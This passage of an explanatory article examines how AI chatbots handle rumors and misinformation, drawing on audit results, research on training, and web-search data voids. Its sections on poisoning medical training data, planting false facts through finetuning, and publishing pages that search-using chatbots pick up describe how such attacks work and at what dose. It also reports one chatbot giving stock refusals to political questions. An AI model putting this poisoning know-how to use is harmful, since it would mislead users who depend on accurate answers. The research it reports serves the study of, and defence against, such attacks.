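NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It sells its reliability ratings and licenses its catalog of false claims, and it seeks AI companies among its customers for both. It also offers to test companies' models for a fee. In June 2026 it launched its own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, which costs $6 a month and answers only from publishers that NewsGuard rates as reliable. The announcement from NewsGuard (2026) contrasts the product with leading models that spread false claims "35 percent of the time". That figure is from August 2025. NewsGuard had published a lower one by the time of the launch, and the average across the nine editions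 is also lower.

This is a reason to read the press releases carefully, but it does not make the underlying grades wrong. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, tested some of the same chatbots on similar claims and found a similar range of failure rates.

### Chatbots against search engines

A chatbot's error rate is more informative when compared with that of ordinary web search. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, makes this comparison. NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. In mid-July, NewsGuard entered the 30 questions by hand into six chatbots. NPR entered them into four search engines and collected the AI summaries that three of them place above their links.

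After Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv in June, Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots corrected the false claim.

NPR graded each answer on whether it began with a correct reply or a direct challenge to the false premise, whether it accurately analyzed the premise or the sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three criteria counted as a debunk, one that met none as a complete failure, and any other as "muddled". The chatbots debunked the false narrative about three quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots failed completely, leaving the narrative unchallenged, in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while search engines did so on 18 of 120 first pages of results (15%).

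NPR graded the search engines leniently. A page of results passed if it had one relevant link that did not repeat the falsehood uncritically, even though a user might never click on it. But one of the four engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the number of failures on narratives from Moscow. The test had only 15 narratives and 30 failures in all, so the exact size of the chatbots' lead is uncertain. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people would be safer searching for themselves.

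The 62 AI summaries NPR collected did worse than both the chatbots and the plain links, although they debunked the narrative more often than not. Results varied widely by company. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly debunked the claims. Bing's appeared for fewer than half of the questions and mostly failed to debunk the claims, while DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

Google told NPR that it disagreed with the method, saying that many of the "failed" answers offered useful context and links and that such questions are rare in normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Microsoft said its answers were based on search results. After NPR shared the questions that had failed on Bing, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Meta and Anthropic described their safeguards in general terms, and OpenAI pointed to its published rules for model behavior, which call for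 evidence from reliable sources. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not reply.

### Today's news, and elections

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on questions about the day's news, which are closer to routine use than questions about foreign propaganda. On each of 14 days in February 2026, the team collected new articles from six regional BBC News services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model turned each day's articles into 25 multiple-choice questions per service, each about a specific detail such as a figure or a location. The team then put all 2,100 questions to six models with web search switched on.

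| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash had also written the questions, so its narrow lead over Grok means little. The multiple-choice format helped every model. When the team repeated one day's test in April without the answer options, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%, but the ranking stayed the same.

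These scores are high for questions about events that journalists had reported only hours earlier. But the wrong answers were seldom rumors. For example, one Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant crews, but a model found an English page with the more common figure of 10–12% and answered 10%. The team attributes more than 70% of the errors to such mismatched sources or to searches that found nothing useful. When the team added a false detail to the question, the accuracy of the four models they tested fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, which suggests that a high score on well-formed questions is little evidence of how a model treats a rumor the user already believes.

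Accuracy in the BBC test also varied by language, at 79% in Hindi and 89–91% for the other five services. Russian was close to English, whereas NewsGuard's *January 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) found that chatbots failed on more than half of the prompts in Russian and in Chinese. The two results are compatible because BBC journalists write accurate Russian articles that a search can find, while a false claim popular with Russian state media may have far more supporting pages in Russian than in English. The models in the BBC test were also a year newer.

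Forum AI, a startup led by Meta's former head of news partnerships, Campbell Brown, got much worse results when it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained at least one factual error, and for Grok the share was nearly 52%.

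The 90% figure combines three faults, two of which can occur in an entirely true answer. The 36% figure is more relevant, but it depends on how long the answers are. If each statement had a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, an answer with 22 statements would have a 36% chance of containing an error. Under this measure, a wrong date in an otherwise sound explanation counts as much as a claim that someone rigged the vote.

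Forum AI also graded the answers using an AI model it built with advice from experts. Brown argued that outside testing is needed because AI companies are "grading their own homework". Anthropic said that it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data and that it trains Claude to be even-handed. The other three companies did not comment.

### Old and new conspiracy theories

Chatbots might handle decades-old rumors better than new ones, because the old ones have been refuted many times. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. It covered five established conspiracy theories, about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the September 11 attacks, Barack Obama's birthplace, "chemtrails" from aircraft and the supposed "Great Replacement" of white populations. It also covered four claims that were recent when the team collected its data in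 late 2024: that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton, that Haitian immigrants were eating pets, that the July attempt on Donald Trump's life was staged, and that Trump had rigged the 2024 election.

The team asked seven chatbots between 5 and 15 questions about each theory, posing as someone "casually curious". They recorded what each answer did, such as countering the theory with facts, pointing to reliable sources, staying non-committal or presenting both sides as equals. One answer could do several of these things.

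A theory's age did not reliably predict how firmly the chatbots pushed back on it. As expected, they pushed back firmly on theories about September 11, Obama's birthplace and chemtrails, but they did the same with a theory about Hurricane Milton that was only weeks old. They were weaker on the two theories about Trump. They were most permissive about the oldest theory, on the Kennedy assassination, where they often set out the rival explanations side by side and encouraged the user to look further.

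FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that developers have trained their chatbots hardest on topics that could embarrass them, such as racism and national tragedies. That would fit the pattern, but the team could see only the chatbots' answers, not their training. They also note that real questions about the Kennedy case remain open, and to that extent a non-committal answer may be right.

The answers depended as much on the chatbot as on the theory. Perplexity countered claims and cited sources most consistently. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a stock refusal to 36 questions, mostly on politics. Grok 2 Mini's "Fun Mode", which xAI removed that December, treated the claim that the 2024 election was rigged as an open question whose truth "much like dark matter, remains elusive".

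### Why the rates disagree

The table sets one headline figure from each audit beside the event that it counts.

| Audit | Subject of the questions | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Ten false claims in the news | Answers that repeat the claim, with or without a caveat | 35% |
| NPR, July 2026 | Fifteen foreign propaganda narratives | Answers that never challenge the narrative | 7% |
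| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Details from same-day BBC articles | Wrong multiple-choice answers | 12% |
| Forum AI, reported May 2026 | Elections | Answers with at least one factual error | 36% |
| FitzGerald and colleagues, late 2024 | Nine conspiracy theories | Answers without a factual correction | 22–27% |

The choice of claims has a large effect even within one audit. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that false answers fell from 28% to 20% in a single month, and NewsGuard suggests that July had fewer fast-moving events than June. Timing may also explain part of the gap between NewsGuard's usual results and NPR's. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, while some of NPR's narratives were more than six months old, so fact-checkers had had time to publish something a chatbot could find.

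Malign prompts make up a third of NewsGuard's test. A chatbot that refuted every claim for neutral and leading users, but wrote propaganda whenever a malign user asked for it, would score 33% without misleading anyone who sincerely wanted to know. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends these prompts because propagandists do use chatbots this way. That is a good reason to test them, but the single percentage combines two different failures, helping a liar and deceiving an honest user. NPR left out malign prompts.

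The measured failure rate also depends on how a study counts hedged answers. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point. Le Point had published no such story; the claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, Meta AI added that it could not find official confirmation. NPR counted this answer neither as a debunk nor among the 12 that left a narrative unchallenged. NewsGuard counts an answer that repeats a claim with only a caveat as misinformation. If about three quarters of NPR's 180 answers were debunks, roughly 45 were not, so the failure rate could be 7% counting only the unchallenged narratives, or about 25% counting every answer that was not a debunk.

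The rate is even higher under broader definitions. Pew Research Center cites a study of 3,000 answers about the news, in which 45% had at least one significant issue and 81% had some kind of problem.

Results also depend on the chatbot's version and how the auditor accesses it. NewsGuard and NPR typed their questions into the products that the public uses. Suzgun and colleagues sent theirs through a programming interface, which companies provide for other people's software and where the hidden instructions and search tools may differ from those in the app. Google raised this objection to Full Fact's trial. Even in the app, an answer can depend on the user's location, subscription and earlier conversations. Companies also update their models without notice, so failing to reproduce an audit a month later does not show that the auditors made a mistake.

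NPR's result is probably the best guide to how chatbots answer neutral questions about false claims that fact-checkers have already addressed. NPR found that they usually debunk the claim, sometimes give a muddled answer, and occasionally say something plainly false. For claims that are only days old, NewsGuard's higher rates are a better estimate, though its public totals include the malign prompts.

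### Claims that nobody has settled

NewsGuard and NPR started with claims already proved false, and the conspiracy theories had also been refuted, apart from some unresolved questions in the Kennedy case. Auditors need to know the correct answers to grade a chatbot's responses. As a result, the audits measure how chatbots handle debunked rumors much more than how they handle unresolved ones.

A program that replied "That is false" to every question would get a perfect score from NewsGuard. It would do badly in ordinary use because many rumors turn out to be true, as many did in the Twitter study by Zubiaga and colleagues. An audit could catch this fault by including true rumors and penalizing chatbots that deny them. Suzgun and colleagues did test true statements, but these were details the BBC had already published as fact.

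Existing scoring rules also give chatbots little credit for honest doubt. NewsGuard counts non-responses such as "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" toward its fail rate, though that may be the most accurate answer a chatbot can give on the first day of a rumor. To grade such answers fairly, auditors would have to collect rumors while they are still unresolved, put them to the chatbots at once and save the search results from that hour.

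## How does a rumor get into a model during training?

A model can repeat a rumor without searching if people were already arguing about it before the model's knowledge cutoff. Training rewards the model for predicting the next word on each page, with no record of which pages were right.

Take the windshield pits of 1954, and suppose that the training data contains 1,000 passages beginning "The pits in the windshields came from". In this invented example, the next word is "fallout" in 700 of them and "vandals" in the other 300. For each passage, the software calculates a loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that followed. The loss is zero if the model was certain of that word, and it grows as p shrinks. If the model gives "fallout" a probability of p and "vandals" the rest, then:

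average loss = −0.7 ln(p) − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The average loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 0.61 when p is 0.7 and 0.93 when p is 0.95. It is lowest when p is exactly 0.7, the share of passages that blame fallout. Training therefore moves the probability toward the claim's frequency in that context, regardless of what really caused the pits.

The first repetitions of a rumor have the largest effect. Training on a passage raises the score of each next word in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. A word at 1% therefore gets a push of 0.99, while a word at 90% gets a push of 0.10.

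Variety matters because users seldom phrase a question the way a web page did. A thousand copies of one page mainly teach a model to continue that page. If a thousand different pages make the same claim in headlines, forum posts and biographies, the model is trained to produce "fallout" after many different openings, and the simplest way to do that is to link the pits to fallout regardless of the wording.

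Removing every false page from the training data would not fully solve the problem, because a model can also derive false claims from true sentences. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) gives the example of a model trained on the true sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". The model may assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat" because it resembles both.

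### What people say and what is true

*TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of questions that people often answer wrongly, called the errors a model picks up from human text "imitative falsehoods". It warned that making models larger would not fix these errors, because a model that is better at predicting text is also better at predicting popular mistakes. *Truthful AI* (2021) made the same point about GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict text, but also noted that such models are somewhat truthful by default.

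Language models are somewhat truthful partly because they learn to use context to predict the next words. "In 1954, many drivers thought the pits in their windshields came from" should lead to "fallout", while "Scientists concluded that the pits came from" should lead to a different cause. A model that predicts both well can learn that a claim circulates and also that it is false. When a user simply asks what caused the pits, the answer depends on which kind of training text the question resembles, and on the later phase of training, in which developers reward accurate answers.

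That later phase can cause the opposite confusion. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) gave models prompts of the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The answer is yes, whatever p is. When p was false, Llama-3 70B was right 83.2% of the time and Llama-2 70B 77.2%, and both did better than most of the other models. The paper suggests that training for factual accuracy may have taught the models to reject false statements even when the question was only about who believed them. These models are old, but a chatbot discussing a rumor still has to report that people believe it and say whether it is true.

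### Planting false facts

Researchers can study the effect of a false claim in training data by putting one there. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) does this with synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and papers that take a false claim for granted, and the researchers then train another model on them. They studied the method as a safety tool for controlling what a model treats as true, but the results also bear on claims that get into training data by accident.

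The team planted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B after its ordinary training. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or piece of a word), mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

A model that has only memorized a sentence will repeat it when asked, so the team tested tasks that involved the planted facts indirectly. They had the model write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The planted facts affected all three kinds of answers, though the model often did not absorb the most absurd ones. The training documents were in English, but the facts also affected answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

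The team then tried to get the models to reject the false facts. Telling each model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles only slightly lowered its agreement with the planted fact. In a four-turn debate, another model pointed out contradictions, and the trained models often countered with details from the invented documents. Longer reasoning also made little difference. The reasoning model Qwen3-32B mentioned that 350°F was the common advice but still answered 450°F.

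When the false fact was only in the prompt, the model used it in its work but often gave it up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) got better results by first training a model to treat facts in a special part of the prompt as true. Even then, the model resisted argument less well than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. It may therefore be harder to talk a model out of a rumor it learned in training than out of one the user has just brought up.

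Plausibility made a large difference. Slocum and colleagues sorted the facts into four groups. They also used a probe, a simple classifier applied to the numbers inside a model as it processes a statement. In the strictest probe test, on a smaller Llama model, they searched for any signal that would separate the planted falsehoods from true knowledge.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Could the probe pick it out? |
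|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two cases out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

Most rumors resemble the first two groups. They concern recent events, and people pass them on because they could be true.

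The team also compared training on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The model typically began to agree with the false fact somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. To test the effect of variety, they kept the total at 40,000 and changed the number of different instructions used to generate the documents. Training only on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on a varied collection when the question was direct, but much worse when the model had to apply the fact to something else.

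These numbers are not a threshold for rumors on the web, because the experiment's conditions favored the claim. Half of the documents promoted it, none of the others were included to rebut it, and the model trained on them last. A real rumor is a tiny part of a much larger collection, and it competes with denials and other text on the subject. Under the experiment's conditions, training instilled a plausible falsehood more firmly than many people would have guessed.

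### One token in 100,000

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary training by training models from scratch. They simulated an attack on The Pile, a widely used collection of training text, by replacing some of it with false medical articles. When they replaced 0.001% of the tokens, the resulting model was more likely to produce medical errors.

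According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, most of the models were small, with 1.3 billion weights, and were trained on 31.4 billion tokens. In the stronger versions of the attack, 0.5% or 1% of the training text came from the false articles. The researchers also trained models with four billion weights on about 105 billion tokens. They then prompted the models with openings such as the name of a disease followed by "treatment", and reviewed hundreds of the continuations by hand.

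The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful continuations rose by 4.8% at the 0.001% dose. According to TechSpot, over 7% of answers contained incorrect information, but that figure is hard to interpret without the error rate of a model trained on clean data. So the harm was modest, and it was hard to notice because the corrupted models matched the clean ones on the standard tests for medical models.

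False text that makes up only one token in 100,000 of a training collection can be a much larger share of the text on a single subject. Suppose text about a certain drug makes up 0.01% of the data. If all the false text is about that drug, it amounts to roughly a tenth of what the model sees on the subject. When the team counted medical terms in The Pile, they found that depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most frequent, while the names of specific medications were among the rarest. A rumor about an obscure subject therefore needs far fewer pages than a rumor about a president to make up the same share of the text on its subject.

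It is less clear whether the share of the data or the number of pages matters more. TechSpot quotes the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2, with 70 billion weights and two trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles. This estimate assumes that the share matters more, and the team did not test it by training a model of that size.

A rumor can get into training data without an attacker, through sites where anyone can post. The supplement classes general web pages, discussion sites and YouTube subtitles as vulnerable to misinformation, and medical journals, court opinions and Wikipedia as stable. It adds that a false Wikipedia edit could still get into the data if it was online when someone copied the site.

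Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's output against a database of established medical relationships, and their method caught 91.9% of the harmful content. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, about 81% of what it flagged was harmful. The method works for a drug that doctors have used for decades, but it would not help with a new rumor, because no database yet shows whether the rumor is true.

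### Pages that announce they are false

Developers could try to label false pages instead of removing them. Slocum and colleagues tested this by adding a notice to the top of every document, saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. In a stronger version, the notice also listed which parts were untrue. The model absorbed plausible claims about as well as it did without the labels, and only the most absurd claims were absorbed less. Yet the same model easily identified the documents as false when asked whether they were trustworthy.

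This is strange to a reader but makes more sense for a model trained to predict text. The notice takes up a few lines, and training still rewards the model for predicting the false story in the hundreds of words that follow. The model could learn that the story holds only in documents with such a notice, but in these experiments it mostly did not.

One method that did work was to train the model on conversations instead of documents, with an instruction to pretend that the false facts were true. When the team removed the instruction, the false belief disappeared. They suggest that the training changed how the model role-plays but not how it ordinarily answers. The same instruction was less effective when placed at the top of a document.

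The form of the warning may also matter. In informal finetuning experiments, LessWrong user gabeorosan likewise found that "The document below is false" had little effect. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or adding a credible expert who called it false, reduced the model's belief significantly. gabeorosan guesses that this is because ordinary training text contains many novels and expert rebuttals, but few documents that begin with a statement that they are false.

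If that guess is right, a normal fact check is much less risky as training material than a false story with a disclaimer above it. Slocum and colleagues' documents supported the false claim throughout the text below the disclaimer. Most of a fact check explains why the claim is wrong, often with the correct account, so the model also trains on predicting the correction. These experiments show that a short disclaimer above an otherwise unchanged story is poor protection, but they do not show that debunking a rumor online causes the next generation of models to learn it.

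### Learning which sources to trust

Next-word training could lead a model to rely more on an encyclopedia than on an anonymous post, much as a careful reader does, because text from reliable sources is more useful for predicting other text. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tests this in an artificial setting.

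In one experiment, researchers replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases. If "xyz" stood for Cleopatra, a training question might ask what xyz did, with the answer "queen". Other lines in the data gave an identity for each alias, and each line began with one of two random strings that served as the names of two sources. The identities were always correct after one string and always wrong after the other. The model, which had 2.8 billion weights, had to learn which source was reliable by comparing these identities with the answers to the questions.

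The second stage introduced new aliases. Both sources were now accurate, and there were no questions to check them against. The model still absorbed more from the source that had been reliable before. The difference was small, but it held up over 20 runs with different strings and aliases. It was larger in bigger models and became noticeable at around one billion weights.

Learned trust of this kind can also lead a model to absorb falsehoods. In another version, the reliable source was occasionally wrong and the unreliable one occasionally right. When the sources' reputations were strong enough, the model absorbed the reliable source's errors more than the unreliable source's true claims. The Telegraph, for example, carried the false story about a Chinese cargo plane flying to Iran, and a model that had learned to trust newspapers would absorb that story more readily.

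When the team asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a third source it had not seen before than with the reliable one. This result remains unexplained.

The effect is hard to find with realistic documents. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their false documents to cite more or less credible people and institutions, and this made no strong difference to how well the model absorbed the false claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language made the model absorb them somewhat less well, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain. The artificial experiment used two clearly marked sources, one always right and the other always wrong. On the web, a source's record is mixed, and the source of a text may not be given.

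Models weigh sources when conflicting claims appear in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models and found that they favored information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media. But repeating the claim from the weaker source reversed this preference. If something similar happens in training, a rumor on thousands of minor sites could outweigh a correction on one reliable site. Nobody has shown that this happens, but it is likely, given that frequency matters in training.

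### Rumors frozen at the cutoff

If a claim is still unsettled when the training data ends, the model's weights won't contain what people establish later. For example, an imaginary model's data might end on July 12, 2026, two days after the window broke on the Ryanair flight from Thessaloniki. The events in the table are real, but the model's training data is a guess.

| Claim | Probably in the training data | Missing from the training data |
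|---|---|---|
| The passenger was partly outside | Early stories, some with "reportedly" and some without | The flight attendant's account and O'Leary's denial in September |
| A piece of the engine broke the window | Greek news reports | The NTSB's finding that engine fragments struck the fuselage |
| The picture of the wrecked window is real | Perhaps the picture's captions and the posts that shared it | The Irish fact check of July 29 |

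Suppose a user asks this model about the accident in December, without web search. If the model calls the engine story unconfirmed, its answer is out of date, because investigators have largely resolved the question since July. If it treats the picture as real, it repeats a fake that fact-checkers exposed within weeks. The old data makes the model too doubtful in the first case and too trusting in the second, so a general instruction to be more skeptical would not fix both.

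Few rumors are still unresolved at a model's training cutoff because most are settled quickly, typically within hours in the Twitter study by Zubiaga and colleagues. Those most likely to be unresolved are claims that depend on the outcome of an accident inquiry, a trial or a scientific dispute.

A correction published just before the training cutoff may not outweigh the rumor. If 900 pages repeated a rumor over two weeks and 20 corrected it on the last day, about 98% of the pages would support the rumor. Encyclopedia entries and retrospectives published over the next year might reverse the balance, but they would not be in the model's training data.

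Slocum and colleagues used false claims about events after Llama's cutoff to test how a model behaves when nothing in its data contradicts a claim. They picked surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false version was that these events had not happened. Before the extra training, Llama declined about half of the open-ended questions about the events, saying that they fell after its cutoff. When it did answer, it often favored the false version, which looked more likely without the news. After training on documents that gave only the false version, it declined only about 20% of the time, and wrong answers replaced much of its appropriate caution.

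A model with a later training cutoff can learn the correction if enough pages include it. Other models will have written some of those pages. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) found that when models write new articles from earlier model-written ones, false claims can stay in the text even as fewer articles endorse them.

### Does repetition work on models as it does on people?

People rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, and *CogBias* (2026) draws a parallel with models that are highly confident in false information that appeared often in their training data. But the most direct experiments have repeated claims in a model's input, which does not change its weights. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which OpenAI's text-davinci-003 rated statements as truer, but not as more interesting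 or important, if they had already appeared in its input.

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested four small, newer models on the same 100 statements. Each model played a social media user and read five news feeds of four posts. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other posts appeared once each. In the same conversation, the model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The team collected 336,000 ratings, asking about truth in some runs and about importance, interest or sentiment in others. If repetition raises all four kinds of rating, it has made the statement generally more appealing, which psychologists call a mere exposure effect.

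| Model | Change in truth rating | Change in importance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 |

Only Gemma clearly resembled people, in that repetition raised its truth ratings more than its other ratings. Repetition raised all of Qwen's ratings, especially for importance. Llama's truth ratings barely changed. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change significantly, and it rated repeated statements as less interesting.

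Where repetition raised truth ratings, it raised them most for doubtful claims. The fitted line for Gemma predicts that a statement rated 2 when new would get about 3.6 after repetition, while one rated 6 would get about 6.1. A model's initial doubt may therefore not protect it. But the posts around a statement accounted for about as much of the variation in ratings as the statement itself, so these figures could change with a different feed.

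The effect differs between people and models. Human memory fades, and *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* notes that the effect weakens as more time passes between hearing a statement and judging it. In Bouleimen and colleagues' experiment, all five copies were still in the model's input when it gave its rating. People also remain familiar with a statement after a conversation ends, whereas a model whose weights stay fixed starts the next conversation without that familiarity, unless the service saves the text and supplies it again.

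Repetition in training has a lasting effect, but it is a different process that a rating experiment like this one cannot measure. Repetition across thousands of documents adjusts the model's weights, which can change how it writes oven software as well as how it answers a direct question.

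## Does web search make a model repeat fewer rumors?

Web search lets a model find corrections published after its training data ended, but also the rumor itself. In NewsGuard's audits, debunks and false answers both rose as chatbots gained search, but the claims tested and the chatbots themselves also changed, so the audits can't isolate the effect of search.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested that effect more directly. It asked 15 models from four companies to rate political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had checked over 18 years. Web search improved the ratings moderately, but the models became reliable only when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles. This suggests that the models had more trouble finding the right page than reading it, although a summary of a fact check also makes the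 task fairly easy.

### Four steps from question to answer

In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih, but Denmark's military command told NewsGuard that it had no such instructor. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), by NewsGuard's editor for AI and foreign influence, reports that chatbots from You.com and Meta repeated the story as fact. They probably found it through web search, but this can't be confirmed because their searches weren't visible.

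The model begins by writing a search query. If a user asks how Jepp Hansen died, the obvious query is something like "Jepp Hansen F-16 pilot". According to Sadeghi, the name was associated only with an obscure 19th-century Danish American immigrant before the rumor. Nearly every page that matches the whole query will therefore be about the false story. A search for "Danish soldiers killed in Ukraine" would have had a better chance of finding ordinary news coverage.

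Invented web pages appear in chatbots' answers more often when the question uses the pages' own wording. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, published pages containing invented claims, then asked three chatbots neutral questions about the claims. The pages appeared in 52 of 168 answers. When the team added two phrases from each page to the question, the pages appeared in 65. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) raises the related concern that a chatbot that accepts a false assumption in a question may then retrieve poor sources that support it.

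Next, a search engine ranks the matching pages. It typically favors pages that are recent, share the query's words and have links from other sites, and a determined publisher can influence all three. According to Ridl, a site about Russian affairs, the pro-Kremlin Pravda network aggressively optimizes its websites for search engines. The French agency Viginum also found that links to the network's sites had been systematically inserted into Wikipedia articles.

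An AI summary may also draw on sites that an ordinary search would not show on its first page. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found that 29.8% of the domains cited in the summaries above Google's search results did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. That may be an improvement, because the cited domains were on average more credible than the ones on the first page.

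The software then copies text, often only excerpts, from some of the pages into the model's input, so a correction near the end of an article can be left out. Readers also lose some warning signs. Guerra and colleagues point out that a page of search results lets people see that the sources are an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums, whereas a chatbot gives them a single fluent answer.

Finally, the model writes its answer using both the retrieved text and its weights. Researchers have studied conflicts between the two for years. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023), for example, tested whether models given invented passages that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome would follow the passages or their training. A new rumor seldom creates such a conflict, because it is too recent to be in the weights. The answer then largely follows the retrieved pages, unless the developer has trained the model to be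 wary of thin evidence.

### When hardly anyone else has written about it

The Jepp Hansen story filled a data void, a search topic with so little reliable material that a few poor pages dominate the results. Golebiewski and boyd, who first described data voids in search engines, identified five situations that produce them. One is breaking news, when people start searching before reporters have the facts. After the mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, false claims that left-wing groups were responsible went online before any official information did. The other four are newly coined terms, old terms that reliable writers no longer use, unusual wordings for a familiar subject, and loaded questions that no serious source has addressed.

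Guerra and colleagues created 56 data voids of these five kinds. For each one, they invented a harmless claim and published a single web page about it. One page said that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red because the color shows up well in humid haze. After 25 days, the team asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in neutral, excited and skeptical tones, which produced 504 answers. The invented page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a cited source.

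The choice of website mattered most. Pages on a site more than six years old appeared in 78% of Gemini's answers, 52% of Sonar Pro's and 38% of ChatGPT's. Pages on brand-new sites that the team had not submitted to a search engine never appeared. Breaking-news claims had the highest odds of appearing, about 3.6 times the average, while conspiracy claims had about 0.3 times the average. The team suspects that recency helped the breaking-news claims and that safeguards limited the conspiracy claims, but it didn't test either explanation.

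Of the 149 answers that used a page's content, only 40 included a warning or expressed doubt. The other 109 make up about 22% of all the answers. That figure can't be applied to ordinary use, because the team asked only about claims that nobody else had written about. Repeating the page was also fairly reasonable in some cases. Suppose the only page about "algorithmic sanctuary zones" defines them as places without sensors or tracking. A chatbot can hardly do better than repeat the definition and add that it found only one source, though most of the answers left out that warning.

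A void can form around a single claim even when its subject is famous. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI-generated search results included the false claim that President Donald Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vice President JD Vance, who had supposedly died of it too. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, blames the AI's poor merging of several sources and a coordinated prank. Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group that writes falsehoods for AI systems to pick up, had made Vance's death from rabies a running joke. Mirchandani (2026), in *Everything is not okay with DuckDuckGo and its AI*, also treats the case as coordinated misinformation fooling an AI system.

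Many pages discuss Trump, but hardly anyone had a reason to write that he did not have rabies. The model could not rule the story out from its training data either, since a president can die after that data ends. A person would notice that no major news site was reporting a sitting president's death and conclude that it had not happened. But missing coverage leaves no passage to copy into a model's input. To use this clue, the software would have to run another search, and the model would have to treat the lack of results as evidence against the story.

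### Before and after the fact check

Most data voids around a rumor shrink once somebody checks the claim, but by then many people have already seen it. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) cites estimates that false information can reach peak visibility within 72 seconds and get 95% of its views within 24 hours. More than 400 fact-checking organizations publish about 110,000 fact checks a year, or roughly 300 a day. False rumors often take many hours to settle, as in Zubiaga and colleagues' Twitter study. Many people will therefore ask a chatbot about a rumor when a search can find little besides the rumor itself.

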